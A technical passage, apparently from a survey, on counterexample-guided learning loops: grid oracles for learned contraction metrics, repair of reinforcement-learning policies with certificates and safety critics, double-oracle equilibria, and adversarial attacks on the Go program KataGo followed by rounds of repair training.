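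The metric's *slack* is the amount by which h lies below 0. A metric with positive slack everywhere is valid, but the oracle may reject it if the slack is less than Lτ. The survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) explains that such tests are conservative because they assume the worst possible variation between grid points and because the bound L may be far too high. In the terms of Löding and colleagues, the oracle is not *honest*, because its answers can exclude a correct candidate.

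The oracle can reject a valid metric because the grid is too coarse. One metric from Preciado's experiments has an L of 19.7 and a slack of at least 0.049 at every point of a grid with 2,001 points per side. On that grid τ is 0.0014, so the oracle requires a slack of 0.028 and accepts the metric. On a grid with 121 points per side, τ is 0.024, so the oracle requires a slack of 0.46 and rejects the same metric.

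### When the loop must stop

Preciado proves that an idealised version of the loop terminates. Fix a grid of N points, and suppose that L never exceeds some bound L̄ for any metric in the learner's family. The learner aims for h ≤ −ε at every stored point, where the training margin ε is at least L̄τ. The proof makes three further assumptions:

- Some metric in the family achieves the margin ε at every point that could enter the store.
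- The learner achieves that margin at every stored point before each call to the oracle.
- Whenever the oracle rejects a metric, it returns a grid point where h really is above −Lτ.

At a stored grid point, h ≤ −ε ≤ −Lτ, so the oracle cannot return that point again. Every rejection therefore adds a new grid point to the store. By the counting proof for finitely many inputs, after at most N additions the next metric must pass. On the finer grid, N is about four million.

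Gradient training breaks the second assumption, because Preciado's learner stops after at most 500 steps per round, even if some stored points have not reached the margin. L is also unbounded over his main family of metrics, so no fixed ε is large enough for all of them. Restricting the parameters to a bounded set bounds L, but that set may contain no metric with the required margin. Rounding can break the third assumption, because an oracle that rounds conservatively may return a stored point only because it cannot decide the comparison there.

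### Rejected with zero loss

The loop can get stuck if the training margin is smaller than the oracle's requirement. The loss at a stored point x is

max(0, h(x) + ε),

which is 0 once the slack reaches ε. Suppose that ε is 0.05, the oracle requires 0.2, and the current metric has a slack of 0.1 throughout the region. The oracle rejects it and returns some grid points. The learner adds them to the store, but the loss is 0 there, as it is at every other point of the region. The gradient is therefore 0 too, the metric stays the same, and the oracle rejects it again for the same reason. More counterexamples cannot help, because no point in the region would give the learner a reason to change anything.

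Preciado calls this a *stall*. In a log it could be mistaken for oscillation, since points already in the store keep failing, but the candidate stays the same instead of changing every round as it would in an oscillating loop. The metric in the example is also already valid, though the loop cannot prove it.

### Multiplying the metric

The obvious remedy is to train for more slack than the oracle requires. Preciado's *margin coupling* does this by resetting ε after each rejection to 1.3 times the requirement the metric just failed, with a minimum of 0.05. A stalled metric then has a positive loss, so the learner has to change it. But changing the metric also changes L, and therefore the requirement in the next round.

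In the worst case, the learner can meet each new margin without making any progress. Multiplying every entry of M by a constant c only changes the units of distance. Since C(x) is linear in M, both h and L become c times as large. Suppose the slack is 0.1 and the requirement is 0.2. Coupling sets the margin to 0.26, which the learner can reach by multiplying the metric by 2.6. The slack is now 0.26, but the requirement has risen to 0.52. The next margin is 0.676, which the learner can reach by multiplying by 2.6 again. The slack is always half the requirement, and after ten rounds L is about 14,000 times its original value.

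This *scale chase* can continue forever only if the family of metrics contains every larger multiple of the starting metric. Preciado's main family generally does not, because its metrics have the form 0.1·I + RᵀR, where I is the identity matrix and the entries of R are linear in the state, and the term 0.1·I does not grow with RᵀR. He constructed the chase in a separate family and checked a finite stretch of it with rigorous arithmetic. No training run produced it, and the proof shows that a learner could respond this way, but not that gradient descent would.

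Dividing h by the trace of M, the sum of its diagonal entries, prevents the loop from changing the slack merely by scaling M. Scaling M multiplies h and the trace by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Preciado calls this the normalised test.

### Twenty runs on each grid

Preciado ran the loop with 20 random seeds in each setting, using the normalised test and at most 12 rounds of retraining. He counted a run as diverged if L grew to more than 100 times its initial value, and as stalled if it failed in any other way.

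| Points per side | Training margin | Certified | Stalled | Diverged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121 | fixed at 0.05 | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| 121 | coupled | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 2,001 | coupled | 19 | 0 | 1 |

The successful runs on the fine grid needed a median of two rounds of retraining. On the coarse grid, coupling prevented the stall, but every run diverged instead, with L growing by a factor of up to 9.9 million. The labels "stalled" and "diverged" describe only what happened within the budget, and a run might have behaved differently with a larger one. Training took a median of about 3 milliseconds per round with the fixed margin and about a second with the coupled one, which fits the explanation that the loss was already 0 in most of the stalled rounds.

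Preciado attributes the divergence to the metric's shape, explaining that the learner gained some slack by making the metric vary more from state to state, but L rose faster than the slack. The metric's scale was not the cause, because the normalised test ignores scale.

The learner could not have caught up with the coupled margin. At the origin the system does not move and every gap shrinks at rate 1, so C = −1.2M there. The trace of M is at least twice its smallest eigenvalue, so the normalised slack at the origin cannot exceed 0.6 for any metric. On the coarse grid, the coupled margin passes 0.6 once L is above 20, so coupling made an achievable requirement impossible to meet. The initial metric has an L of at least 1, so by the time a run counted as diverged, its L was above 100 and its margin above 3.

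One of the fixed-margin runs on the coarse grid found a metric that the oracle accepts, so the family contains one. The other 39 runs on that grid therefore failed because the loop is incomplete.

### No benefit from the remedies on the fine grid

To see whether normalisation and coupling helped, Preciado tried all four combinations on the fine grid with the same seeds and budgets.

| Test | Training margin | Certified |
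|---|---|---|
| Without normalisation | fixed | 20 of 20 |
| Without normalisation | coupled | 20 of 20 |
| Normalised | fixed | 20 of 20 |
| Normalised | coupled | 19 of 20 |

The simplest version of the loop did as well as any other. Results on a damped pendulum were similar, with 20 of 20 runs certified using a fixed margin and 19 of 20 using a coupled one. Limiting the size of the parameters made no difference. On the fine grid, 19 of 20 runs with the normalised test and a coupled margin still succeeded, and on the coarse grid all 20 still diverged.

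The loop succeeded because the finer grid reduced τ, and with it the requirement, by a factor of almost 17. Coupling made little difference on this grid. Among the 19 metrics certified in the main experiment, the largest requirement was 0.038, and 1.3 times that is still slightly below the minimum margin of 0.05. In the runs without normalisation, the coupled margin never rose above the minimum, so fixed and coupled training were identical.

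Preciado also replaced the polynomial formula for M with a small neural network of six hidden units. This version used a grid of 8,001 points per side, or 64 million points. The loop certified 13 of 20 runs, after a median of one round of retraining, and the other seven diverged. Only one of the 13 certified metrics also passed on the grid of 2,001 points per side. The 13 metrics had a median L of 413, compared with 8.6 for the polynomial metrics. The networks may vary more sharply than the polynomials, or the method that bounds L may be looser for them. Preciado also changed the training settings, so the experiment cannot separate these causes.

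### Refining the grid instead of retraining

Retraining is the wrong response if the rejected metric is already valid. Preciado tested three certified metrics, unchanged, on successively finer grids, and they passed at 481, 961 and 1,921 points per side. Any metric with positive slack will pass on some fine enough finite grid, provided that the bound L stays finite.

*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024), which concerns systems with random disturbances, builds this choice into the loop. Its verifier separates *hard* violations, where the certificate's own condition fails, from points that fail only the stricter grid requirement. If there are no hard violations, the verifier splits the cells around the failing points and leaves the certificate unchanged, so a valid certificate is never retrained. Otherwise it returns all the violations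 to the learner. The learner is still not consistent, because it keeps counterexamples in a fixed-size store and replaces some of them at random each round.

*Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) puts the oracle's requirement into the training loss and adds a term intended to keep the Lipschitz constant small. Training then discourages certificates that are hard to verify, instead of accounting for the higher requirement only in the next round. The loop verified two systems, each with two variables, one after four rounds and the other after two. It runs until it succeeds or reaches a time limit, and has no termination proof. Preciado suggests a similar loss for his own loop but does not test it.

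### Grids in higher dimensions

Finer grids quickly become unaffordable as the number of variables grows. Suppose the region is a box that extends a distance B from the centre in each of n variables. With k grid points per side, the farthest a state can be from the nearest grid point is half the diagonal of a cell, so

τ = B√n / (k − 1).

A metric with slack s is sure to pass once Lτ ≤ s, which requires

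k ≥ 1 + B√n × L/s

points per side, and kⁿ points in total. For Preciado's 19 certified metrics, the median ratio of measured slack to L was 0.0057. If that ratio stayed the same in higher dimensions, which he did not test, the grid would need about 250,000 points for two variables, 2.4 × 10¹¹ for four and 4.1 × 10¹⁷ for six. At a billion points per second, the check would take four minutes for four variables and 13 years for six, in every round of the loop.

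An oracle can split the region into boxes only where it needs to, instead of using a uniform grid. Preciado's version certified one of the polynomial metrics with 121 boxes in 0.12 seconds, while the grid oracle took 3.2 seconds. In a loop for a system with three variables, his oracle certified 11 of 20 runs. In the other nine, it reached its limit of 12,000 boxes, and retraining left the metric unchanged because the loss was already 0. These runs also stalled, but because of the box limit rather than a coarse grid.

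The largest verified contraction metric among these studies came from certified training, which learns from bounds over boxes instead of counterexamples. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained a controller and a metric together for a drone with ten state variables. For each box, they computed an interval for every entry of a matrix equivalent to C. A theorem about such matrices let them find the largest possible eigenvalue by checking 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations of endpoints instead of 2¹⁰⁰. They divided the region into only 100 boxes by splitting the ranges of two tilt angles. They started with a region one per cent of its final width and gradually enlarged it, each time the loss reached 0. Training took 644 seconds.

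The result does not guarantee that the drone stays inside the verified region. Some simulated flights left it, although the controller brought them back. Harapanahalli and colleagues also do not prove that training always reaches a loss of 0.

### Whether the counterexamples helped

In his last comparison, Preciado tested whether the counterexamples helped. He trained small neural metrics for a model of two connected generators in a power system, on three regions of increasing size. One learner received new points from the oracle after each rejection. Another used the same loss but trained only on its initial 512 random points. Both produced certified metrics in all 20 runs on the smallest region and in none on the two larger ones.

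The smallest region was too easy to reveal a difference, because a typical run succeeded after its first block of training. For the middle region, Preciado rechecked the final metrics with eight times as many boxes. Two from the counterexample loop passed, but none from the learner trained on the fixed points did. Most of the loop's remaining metrics had not failed at any sampled point when the boxes ran out, whereas the other learner's metrics failed a quick check on a small grid. The counterexamples had apparently improved the metrics, but the original verification budget was too small to show it.

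## Reinforcement-learning policies whose repairs change the states they visit

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trying actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusting the policy towards those that earn more reward. Repairing such a policy differs from repairing a classifier because the policy's actions determine which states it reaches next. A repair can steer the policy away from the state where it used to fail, making the old counterexample irrelevant, and into states where it fails in new ways.

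### Two states that seem to contradict each other

Suppose a policy has a single parameter θ. If θ is below 0.5, the policy reaches state A, where it is safe only if θ is above 0.45. Otherwise it reaches state B, where it is safe only if θ is below 0.4. A policy that reaches B therefore always fails, and the safe values are those strictly between 0.45 and 0.5.

Suppose the learner responds to each failure by moving θ by 0.2 in the direction that would help in the state where the policy failed. At θ = 0.4 the policy fails in A, so the learner raises θ to 0.6. The policy now reaches B and fails there, so the learner lowers θ back to 0.4. This cycle repeats forever because each step jumps over the safe values. With steps smaller than 0.05, θ would land on a safe value.

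Storing counterexamples usually prevents oscillation, but here that depends on what the learner stores. If it stores states A and B, it needs θ above 0.45 for A and below 0.4 for B. No value satisfies both, so a consistent learner concludes that no safe policy exists. This conclusion is mistaken because the learner applies the condition at B even to policies that never reach B.

The learner can avoid this false contradiction by storing the start state and simulating each new candidate from there. At θ = 0.47 the run goes to A and is safe, so the candidate passes. The counting proof for finitely many candidates still applies if the simulation is deterministic, because a refuted policy would fail again from its stored start state.

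The ball-packing bound does not apply here because it assumes a limit on how fast the outcome changes with θ, and the outcome jumps at θ = 0.5. Just below 0.5 the policy is safe by a margin of almost 0.05, and at 0.5 it misses the requirement by 0.1. Even without such jumps, long runs can be very sensitive to the parameters. If every step multiplies a small difference by 1.1, a hundred steps multiply it by almost 14,000.

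### Asking an expert about the policy's own states

A policy that learns by copying an expert faces the same difficulty. It trains on the states the expert visited, but one mistake can take it to states the expert never visited, where it may make more mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that a policy that errs with probability ε on the expert's states can make up to T²ε mistakes on average in T steps. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is up to ten mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not affect later states.

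Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

1. Record some of the expert's runs and train a policy to copy them.
2. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states, and add the answers to the dataset.
4. Train a new policy on the whole dataset and return to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, the algorithm returns the policy that did best in validation. The expert acts as the oracle, but it labels every visited state, not just the failures.

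In one test, a simple controller learned to steer a kart in a video game on a track that floats in space. A policy trained only on a human expert's driving did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were all alike and contained no recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., where a stage is about 4,250 units long, the policy trained with the best version of DAgger travelled only 3,030 units on average after 20 rounds, which means many runs still ended early.

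DAgger's guarantee concerns a loss that measures how much a policy departs from the expert. Let ε_N be the lowest average loss that any single policy could achieve on all the states visited in N rounds. A learner has *no regret* if the average loss of its successive policies, each measured on the states of its own round, exceeds ε_N by an amount that shrinks to zero as N grows. Retraining on all the data achieves this when the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. At least one of the N policies must be as good as their average, so its loss on the states it visits is close to ε_N. Ross and colleagues show that, with unlimited runs per round, about T rounds, ignoring logarithms, reduce the gap to the order of 1/T. With only a few runs per round, their bound requires about T² rounds.

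This does not prove that failures end. ε_N may be well above zero, because there may be no policy in the class that can copy the expert everywhere. Even if ε_N is zero, a loss of order 1/T per step still allows a constant number of mistakes per run, any of which could be a crash.

The two-state example shows that every policy can fail while the average loss falls to zero. Let the loss be the square of the amount by which θ misses the condition in the visited state, and start at θ = 0.6. The policy visits B, so the learner lowers θ to 0.4. The policy then visits A, and the learner minimises the sum of the two losses, which gives θ = 0.425. It visits A again, and θ becomes 0.433, then 0.4375, and so on. After k visits to A,

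θ = 0.45 − 0.05/(k + 1).

The loss in each round approaches zero, but θ never reaches 0.45 and every run fails. A margin helps here, as it did for ordinary networks. If the target in state A is 0.46, θ passes 0.45 after six failed visits.

### Repair with a safety critic

David Boetius and Stefan Leue avoid the false contradiction in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* by storing start states as counterexamples. A start state is a counterexample if the current policy reaches an unsafe state from it within a fixed number of steps. The loop simulates the stored start states again after each repair and continues until none of them fails and the oracle finds no new counterexample.

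The repair step is the difficult one. The safety of a run is its lowest safety score at any step, so evaluating a candidate policy means simulating whole runs. Training directly on that score also works badly because the gradient passes through the policy once per step and can become enormous. Boetius and Leue therefore train a *safety critic*, a second network that takes a run's start state and predicts the run's lowest score. The learner then changes the policy until the critic predicts that every stored start state is safe.

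The critic can be wrong, so the method repairs it too. Before each change to the policy, the critic must learn to recognise the start states that currently fail. This inner loop can run forever. Suppose the critic learns that the original policy fails, and the learner moves to a second policy that also fails. The next critic trains only on the second policy's failures and may no longer predict those of the first. The learner can then return to the original policy, which the critic now predicts is safe, and the cycle repeats.

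Boetius and Leue propose keeping the earlier unsafe runs in the critic's training data. Both the start states and the actions in those runs matter, because a start state that was unsafe under the old policy may be safe under the new one. Keeping the runs removes this cause of cycling, but the method still has no termination guarantee. They ran no experiments, so there are no success rates or numbers of rounds to compare.

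### Searching for runs that fail

Most policies are too complex for a verifier, so the oracle has to search for failures in simulation. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021), in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, use a falsifier that fits a statistical model to its simulated runs to predict the safety score from the starting conditions. It then tries the conditions with the largest expected drop below the worst score so far. After finding a failure, it excludes the surrounding region so that it can find others. Each search is limited to 200 runs.

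To repair the policy, the method goes back to the states just before each failure and trains a separate policy from there. It then shifts the original policy towards the separate one on the runs that failed, using small gradient steps so that the rest of the original policy's behaviour changes little. Both the search and the repair can be repeated, but the paper gives no number of rounds.

The table shows the number of failures in 200 runs. The random-search figures come from the *Supplement for Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (2021).

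| Task | Original policy, random search | Original policy, Bayesian search | Policy trained only on failures | Repaired policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 124 | 174 | 52 | 0 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 80 | 102 | 0 or 89 |
| Two-legged walker | 36 | 41 | 145 | 0 |
| Lunar lander | 2 | 41 | 18 | 0 |

The published table lists 89 failures for the pendulum after repair, but the text reports none for any task. The same row also lists 89 for another policy, so the figure may be a copying error.

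Repair can create new failures. For the walker, the policy trained only on failures had more than three times as many failures as the original, including some the original did not have, because it had lost the good behaviour that the original had learned elsewhere. The gentler repair avoided this and took between 230,000 and 2.8 million training steps, including those for the separate policy. Training a new policy on both ordinary and failed runs took between one and eight million.

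Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta acknowledge that they offer no formal guarantee. If 200 independent random runs had produced no failures, one could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below 1.5 per cent. But the search chooses each run based on the previous ones, so even this weaker guarantee does not apply.

A repair also makes earlier test results obsolete, because they describe the policy before the repair. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning* alternates between exploring and practising on counterexamples, and restarts its statistical safety test after each period of practice. Its extended version (2023) proves that this practice does not prevent the agent from converging to a safe policy with the highest possible reward, if one exists, but this does not guarantee that the agent will converge.

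When several agents act together, repairing one can cause another to fail. *Counterexample-Guided Policy Refinement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey, 2023) gives an example on a grid where one agent is about to step onto a burning square. If it moves up instead, it avoids the fire but collides with a second agent arriving at the square above at the same moment. If the learner penalises both kinds of failure at once, the first agent waits one step and then moves up.

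The method first looks for a safe way to reach the goal. Where that fails, it drops the goal and trains the agents only to stay somewhere safe. In a test with two walking robots carrying a package, the search for counterexamples found 156 violations of three safety rules. Eight remained after the first stage and none after the second, and a further search with 200 runs found no new ones. In a test with a robotic ant whose legs act as separate agents, ten of 185 violations remained. Those runs began in states from which no policy could recover.

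Gangopadhyay and colleagues also prove that each update makes the policy safer if the penalty for violations is large enough. But the proof assumes that every repaired run reaches either the goal or a safe region, which is what the repair is meant to achieve. It also measures safety by a total score, which can rise without the failures ever ending.

### Certificates under random disturbances

Random disturbances, such as gusts of wind, can make even a good policy fail occasionally, so the specification has to allow some probability of failure. In the method of Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, a policy must reach a target region without entering an unsafe one, with probability at least p. A second network, V, serves as the certificate and must satisfy four conditions:

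- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 at every start state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- Wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p) outside the target, one step of the system lowers it on average by at least some fixed amount.

For p = 0.9, V must rise from at most 1 to at least 10 before the system can enter an unsafe state. A quantity that is never negative and tends to fall has at most a one in ten chance of rising that far. Similarly, a gambler who starts with one coin and plays only fair games has at most a one in ten chance of ever holding ten. The steady decrease also prevents the system from wandering forever, so it reaches the target safely with probability at least 0.9.

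The certificate still works when a repair changes which states the policy visits, because its conditions cover the whole state space. It can also exempt states that the policy should never reach. In the two-state example, a certificate for θ = 0.47 could exempt B by giving it a value above 1/(1 − p), and the policy's behaviour there would no longer matter.

In each round, the verifier checks V on a grid and uses Lipschitz bounds to cover the states between grid points, much like Preciado's oracle. If it finds violations, the learner retrains the policy and V on them, and the next check uses a finer grid. The loop is sound, but there is no proof that it terminates, and it returns "unknown" after a time limit (three hours in the experiments).

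With well-trained initial policies, the loop certified success probabilities of 93.3 per cent for a simple two-variable system, 92.1 per cent for a pendulum and 90.4 per cent for a collision-avoidance task. To test repair, Žikelić and colleagues started from policies with a fifth as much initial training.

| Task | Only V trained | Policy and V trained |
|---|---|---|
| Two-variable system | failed after 10 rounds | 96.7% after 4 rounds |
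| Collision avoidance | failed after 9 rounds | 80.9% after 3 rounds |
| Pendulum | failed after 7 rounds | failed after 7 rounds |

Changing the policy determined the outcome in two tasks. The pendulum result shows that the loop is incomplete, since the earlier experiment had already found a policy with a valid certificate for the same task. A certificate of 80.9 per cent also allows almost one run in five to fail. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) keeps the loop but changes the certificate to get a tighter bound on the probability.

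A separate search for a certificate may be unnecessary. Reinforcement learning often estimates a *value function*, the total reward a policy can expect from each state, with later rewards counting for less. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with suitable rewards, subtracting this function from a constant gives a valid certificate for a policy that satisfies its specification with probability 1. The proof assumes, among other things, that the average time to reach a rewarded state is bounded. Under these conditions, one only has to evaluate the policy and check the result. The theorem also covers continuous systems, but the experiments used finite ones, where the values could be computed exactly.

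An estimated value function might fail the check. Suppose each step reduces the weight of later rewards by one per cent. If the policy takes up to 100 steps on average to reach a rewarded state, the proof guarantees that the certificate falls by at least 0.0037 per step. With 1,000 steps, the guaranteed fall is only 0.0000004, although the certificate's values can be as high as 100. Small errors in a learned value function could easily hide a fall that small.

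### Repairs several steps before the failure

The action that causes a crash may come long before the crash. If the warehouse robot is 1 metre from the shelf and moving at 2 metres per second, no action can prevent a collision, because it needs 2 metres to stop. The repair has to change an action earlier in the run.

Kresse and colleagues designed their procedure, which changes a controller's actions in selected cells, to handle this problem. Its verifier tracks boxes of possible states forward in time. If a box leads to an unsafe state, the procedure searches for a different action there. If no action works, it moves back one step and searches for an action that makes the next two steps safe, and so on. Each successful search produces a constraint that lists all the safe actions found, which makes it easier to combine with other constraints.

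Two constraints may still require different actions in the same cell. A solver looks for one controller that satisfies all the constraints. If none exists, the procedure pushes some of the conflicting constraints further back in time. It may also discard an old constraint that begins partway through a run, since that constraint came from an earlier controller. It never discards a constraint that begins at the start of a run, because every controller has to start there. This distinction resolved the two-state example.

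After a repair, the verifier restarts from the earliest step the change could affect. The termination proof requires finitely many cells, actions and time steps, and a solver that always finds a joint repair when one exists. The procedure returns "unknown" only when it cannot repair the run from its first step.

The procedure also records *losing* states, from which no available action can prevent a later failure. These states remain losing however the controller changes, so the procedure can reuse them after every repair. In a test where a car had to avoid hitting the one in front, recording them cut the average time for verification and repair from 163 seconds to 29.

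On a larger version of that test, the procedure repaired all five controllers in an average of 19 seconds and proved them safe for all time. It used only the information that collisions were unsafe, and the only new action it tried was full braking. For comparison, Kresse and colleagues trained ordinary neural controllers for another 200,000 steps with rewards for safety, but none was safe in every simulated run. In a spacecraft-docking task, the procedure certified all three controllers. Before repair, one had been safe in only 75.9 per cent of simulated runs. Its repair changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001 per cent of the total.

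In a third task, a car had to steer around two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. The procedure then changed 39 cells in 42 seconds. The simulated runs rarely entered some of these cells. Those cells may contain rare failures that the simulations missed, or the verifier may have raised a false alarm, because its boxes include states that the car cannot reach.

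## Go programs trained against their own exploiters

Whether a game-playing program fails depends on its opponent. A counterexample is therefore a strategy that beats the current program, and the learner repairs the program by training it against that strategy. The oracle can then train a new opponent against the repaired program.

### Answering only the latest opponent

This loop can oscillate even in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the program always plays rock. The oracle answers with paper, so the learner switches to scissors. The oracle then answers with rock, and the learner switches to paper. When the oracle answers with scissors, the third repair returns the program to rock, even though every repair beat the latest opponent.

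Storing the old opponents ends the cycle, but then no single choice is safe against all of them, because each of the three choices loses to one of the others. The designer has to let the program choose at random and judge it by its average score. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, a program that plays each choice a third of the time averages 0 against any opponent, and no program can guarantee more.

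If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy, and their pair of strategies is called an *equilibrium*. Every two-player game with finitely many strategies and directly opposed interests has one, provided the players may randomise.

### The double oracle algorithm

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, describe a loop that finds an equilibrium and provably stops. It keeps a store of strategies for each player:

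1. Put one arbitrary strategy in each store.
2. Solve the restricted game, in which the players may use only stored strategies. The solution is a mixture p for the learner and a mixture q for the opponent.
3. Search the full game for the learner's best strategy against q and the opponent's best strategy against p.
4. If both are already in the stores, return p and q. Otherwise add the new ones and go back to step 2.

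In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with rock, the two stores stay identical:

| Round | Each player's store | Solution of the restricted game | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | rock | paper |
| 2 | rock, paper | paper | scissors |
| 3 | rock, paper, scissors | each a third of the time | nothing new |

In round 2 both players choose paper, which beats rock and draws with itself. In round 3 every option scores 0 on average against the mixture, so no strategy does better than the stored ones and the loop stops.

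The termination proof is another counting argument. If the learner has m possible strategies and the opponent has n, the stores begin with two strategies in total and can hold at most m + n. Every round except the last adds at least one strategy, so the loop stops after at most m + n − 1 rounds.

When the loop stops, p and q are an equilibrium of the full game. Let v be the learner's average score when p plays q. No strategy in the learner's store scores more than v against q, because p and q solve the restricted game. Since the loop has stopped, the store also contains the learner's best response to q in the full game, so no strategy at all scores more than v against q. By the same reasoning, no opponent can hold p below v. Neither player can therefore gain by changing strategy.

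Stopping early is also safe, because the two searches measure the remaining error. The learner's best response to q scores at least the learner's equilibrium value, and the opponent's best response to p holds the learner to at most that value. Once the two scores are close, p is nearly optimal.

The loop needs every strategy in rock-paper-scissors, but often not in larger games. McMahan and colleagues planned routes for a robot across a room where an adversary had hidden a sensor. There were far too many routes to list, but a standard shortest-path algorithm can find the best one against any mixture of sensor positions. The loop took 14 to 47 rounds on seven versions of the problem. On one version it finished in 18 seconds, while a solver that handled the whole game at once took almost two and a half hours, partly because it ran short of memory.

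### How to beat a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by filling every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board wins.

KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the probability of winning, and the program uses the network to search ahead. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move. With a few thousand visits per move, the 2022 version was much stronger than the best human players.

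In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to the weights.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It lured KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained another adversary against the patched program, and it found a different weakness.

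The new attack is *cyclic*. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. The adversary then surrounds KataGo's ring from the outside and captures it. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group first, as a human amateur would. But its network typically estimates a win probability above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

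This adversary won 97 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million visits, where KataGo can take more than an hour per move. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games.

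The adversary beats KataGo but is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs. KataGo beats amateurs, so the three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

### Training on positions from known attacks

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. They wanted a program that would not lose through blunders a human would avoid, and that an adversary trained with little compute could not reliably beat.

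KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already begun the first defence. Since December 2022, some of KataGo's training games have started from positions in which a cyclic attack is under way, at first 0.08 per cent of games and later a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits. But after further training against the new network, the adversary won almost half its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

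Tseng and colleagues repeated the attack on two later networks. Between the two networks, in February 2024, Wu added positions from the group's first two attacks to KataGo's training.

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the defence | original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
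| December 2023 | second cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | second cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | "gift" | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 | second cyclic | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | third cyclic | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | third cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |

Wu's repair stopped both attacks it addressed, but a new variant of the cyclic attack then beat the repaired network. This third cyclic adversary needed only 293 GPU-days of additional training (a GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day). Including all its earlier training, it used 9 per cent as much computation as the network it beat.

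Only the gift attack was a new kind of attack. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones in a position where KataGo could normally capture one stone in return immediately. But a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. This rule so rarely affects the best move that a program learns little about it from ordinary games. The attack succeeds much less often when KataGo searches more, because the mistake shows up within a few moves.

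### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues automated the whole loop of attack and repair. They began with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained the program until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the repaired program. The program played 18 per cent of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its strength in ordinary play.

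Repair took much less compute than finding new attacks. Each repair took between 8 and 85 GPU-days, while each attack took between 238 and 1,195. Over nine rounds, repairs took 282 GPU-days in total and attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as many.

With at least 16 visits, each program usually beat all the earlier adversaries as well as the latest one, so the loop did not oscillate. The training data still contained games from every previous round, which probably kept the program from losing its earlier defences. At 256 visits, the programs quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of games against the adversary they trained on, but they seldom reached 100 per cent.

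New counterexamples continued to appear. The ninth adversary beat the final program in 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536. Training it took 26 per cent as much computation as training the final program, a total that includes the earlier adversaries.

Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries that had never played the programs from the intermediate rounds. At 512 visits, they beat the final program in 81 and 91 per cent of games, using 5 and 9 per cent of its computation respectively. At 4,096 visits, they won only 4 and 5 per cent. The defence had therefore made attacks harder to find against a program that searches deeply, but the ninth adversary shows that they still existed.

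All of these adversaries used a cyclic attack. The rings differed in size and position, and the groups inside them differed in shape, but a person who can defend against one variant can defend against nearly all of them. The program learned to defend against each variant almost separately. The number of variants is huge because the size of the ring, the shape inside it and the strength of the surrounding groups can all change independently. Once an adversary finds one winning variant, its training gives it little incentive to find others.

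The middle rounds show that an unsuccessful search is weak evidence of robustness. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did badly against the programs they had trained on once those programs used 16 visits or more. If the loop had stopped at one of those rounds, its program would have looked robust, but the ninth adversary beat all three. The earlier searches had probably got stuck on weak versions of the attack.

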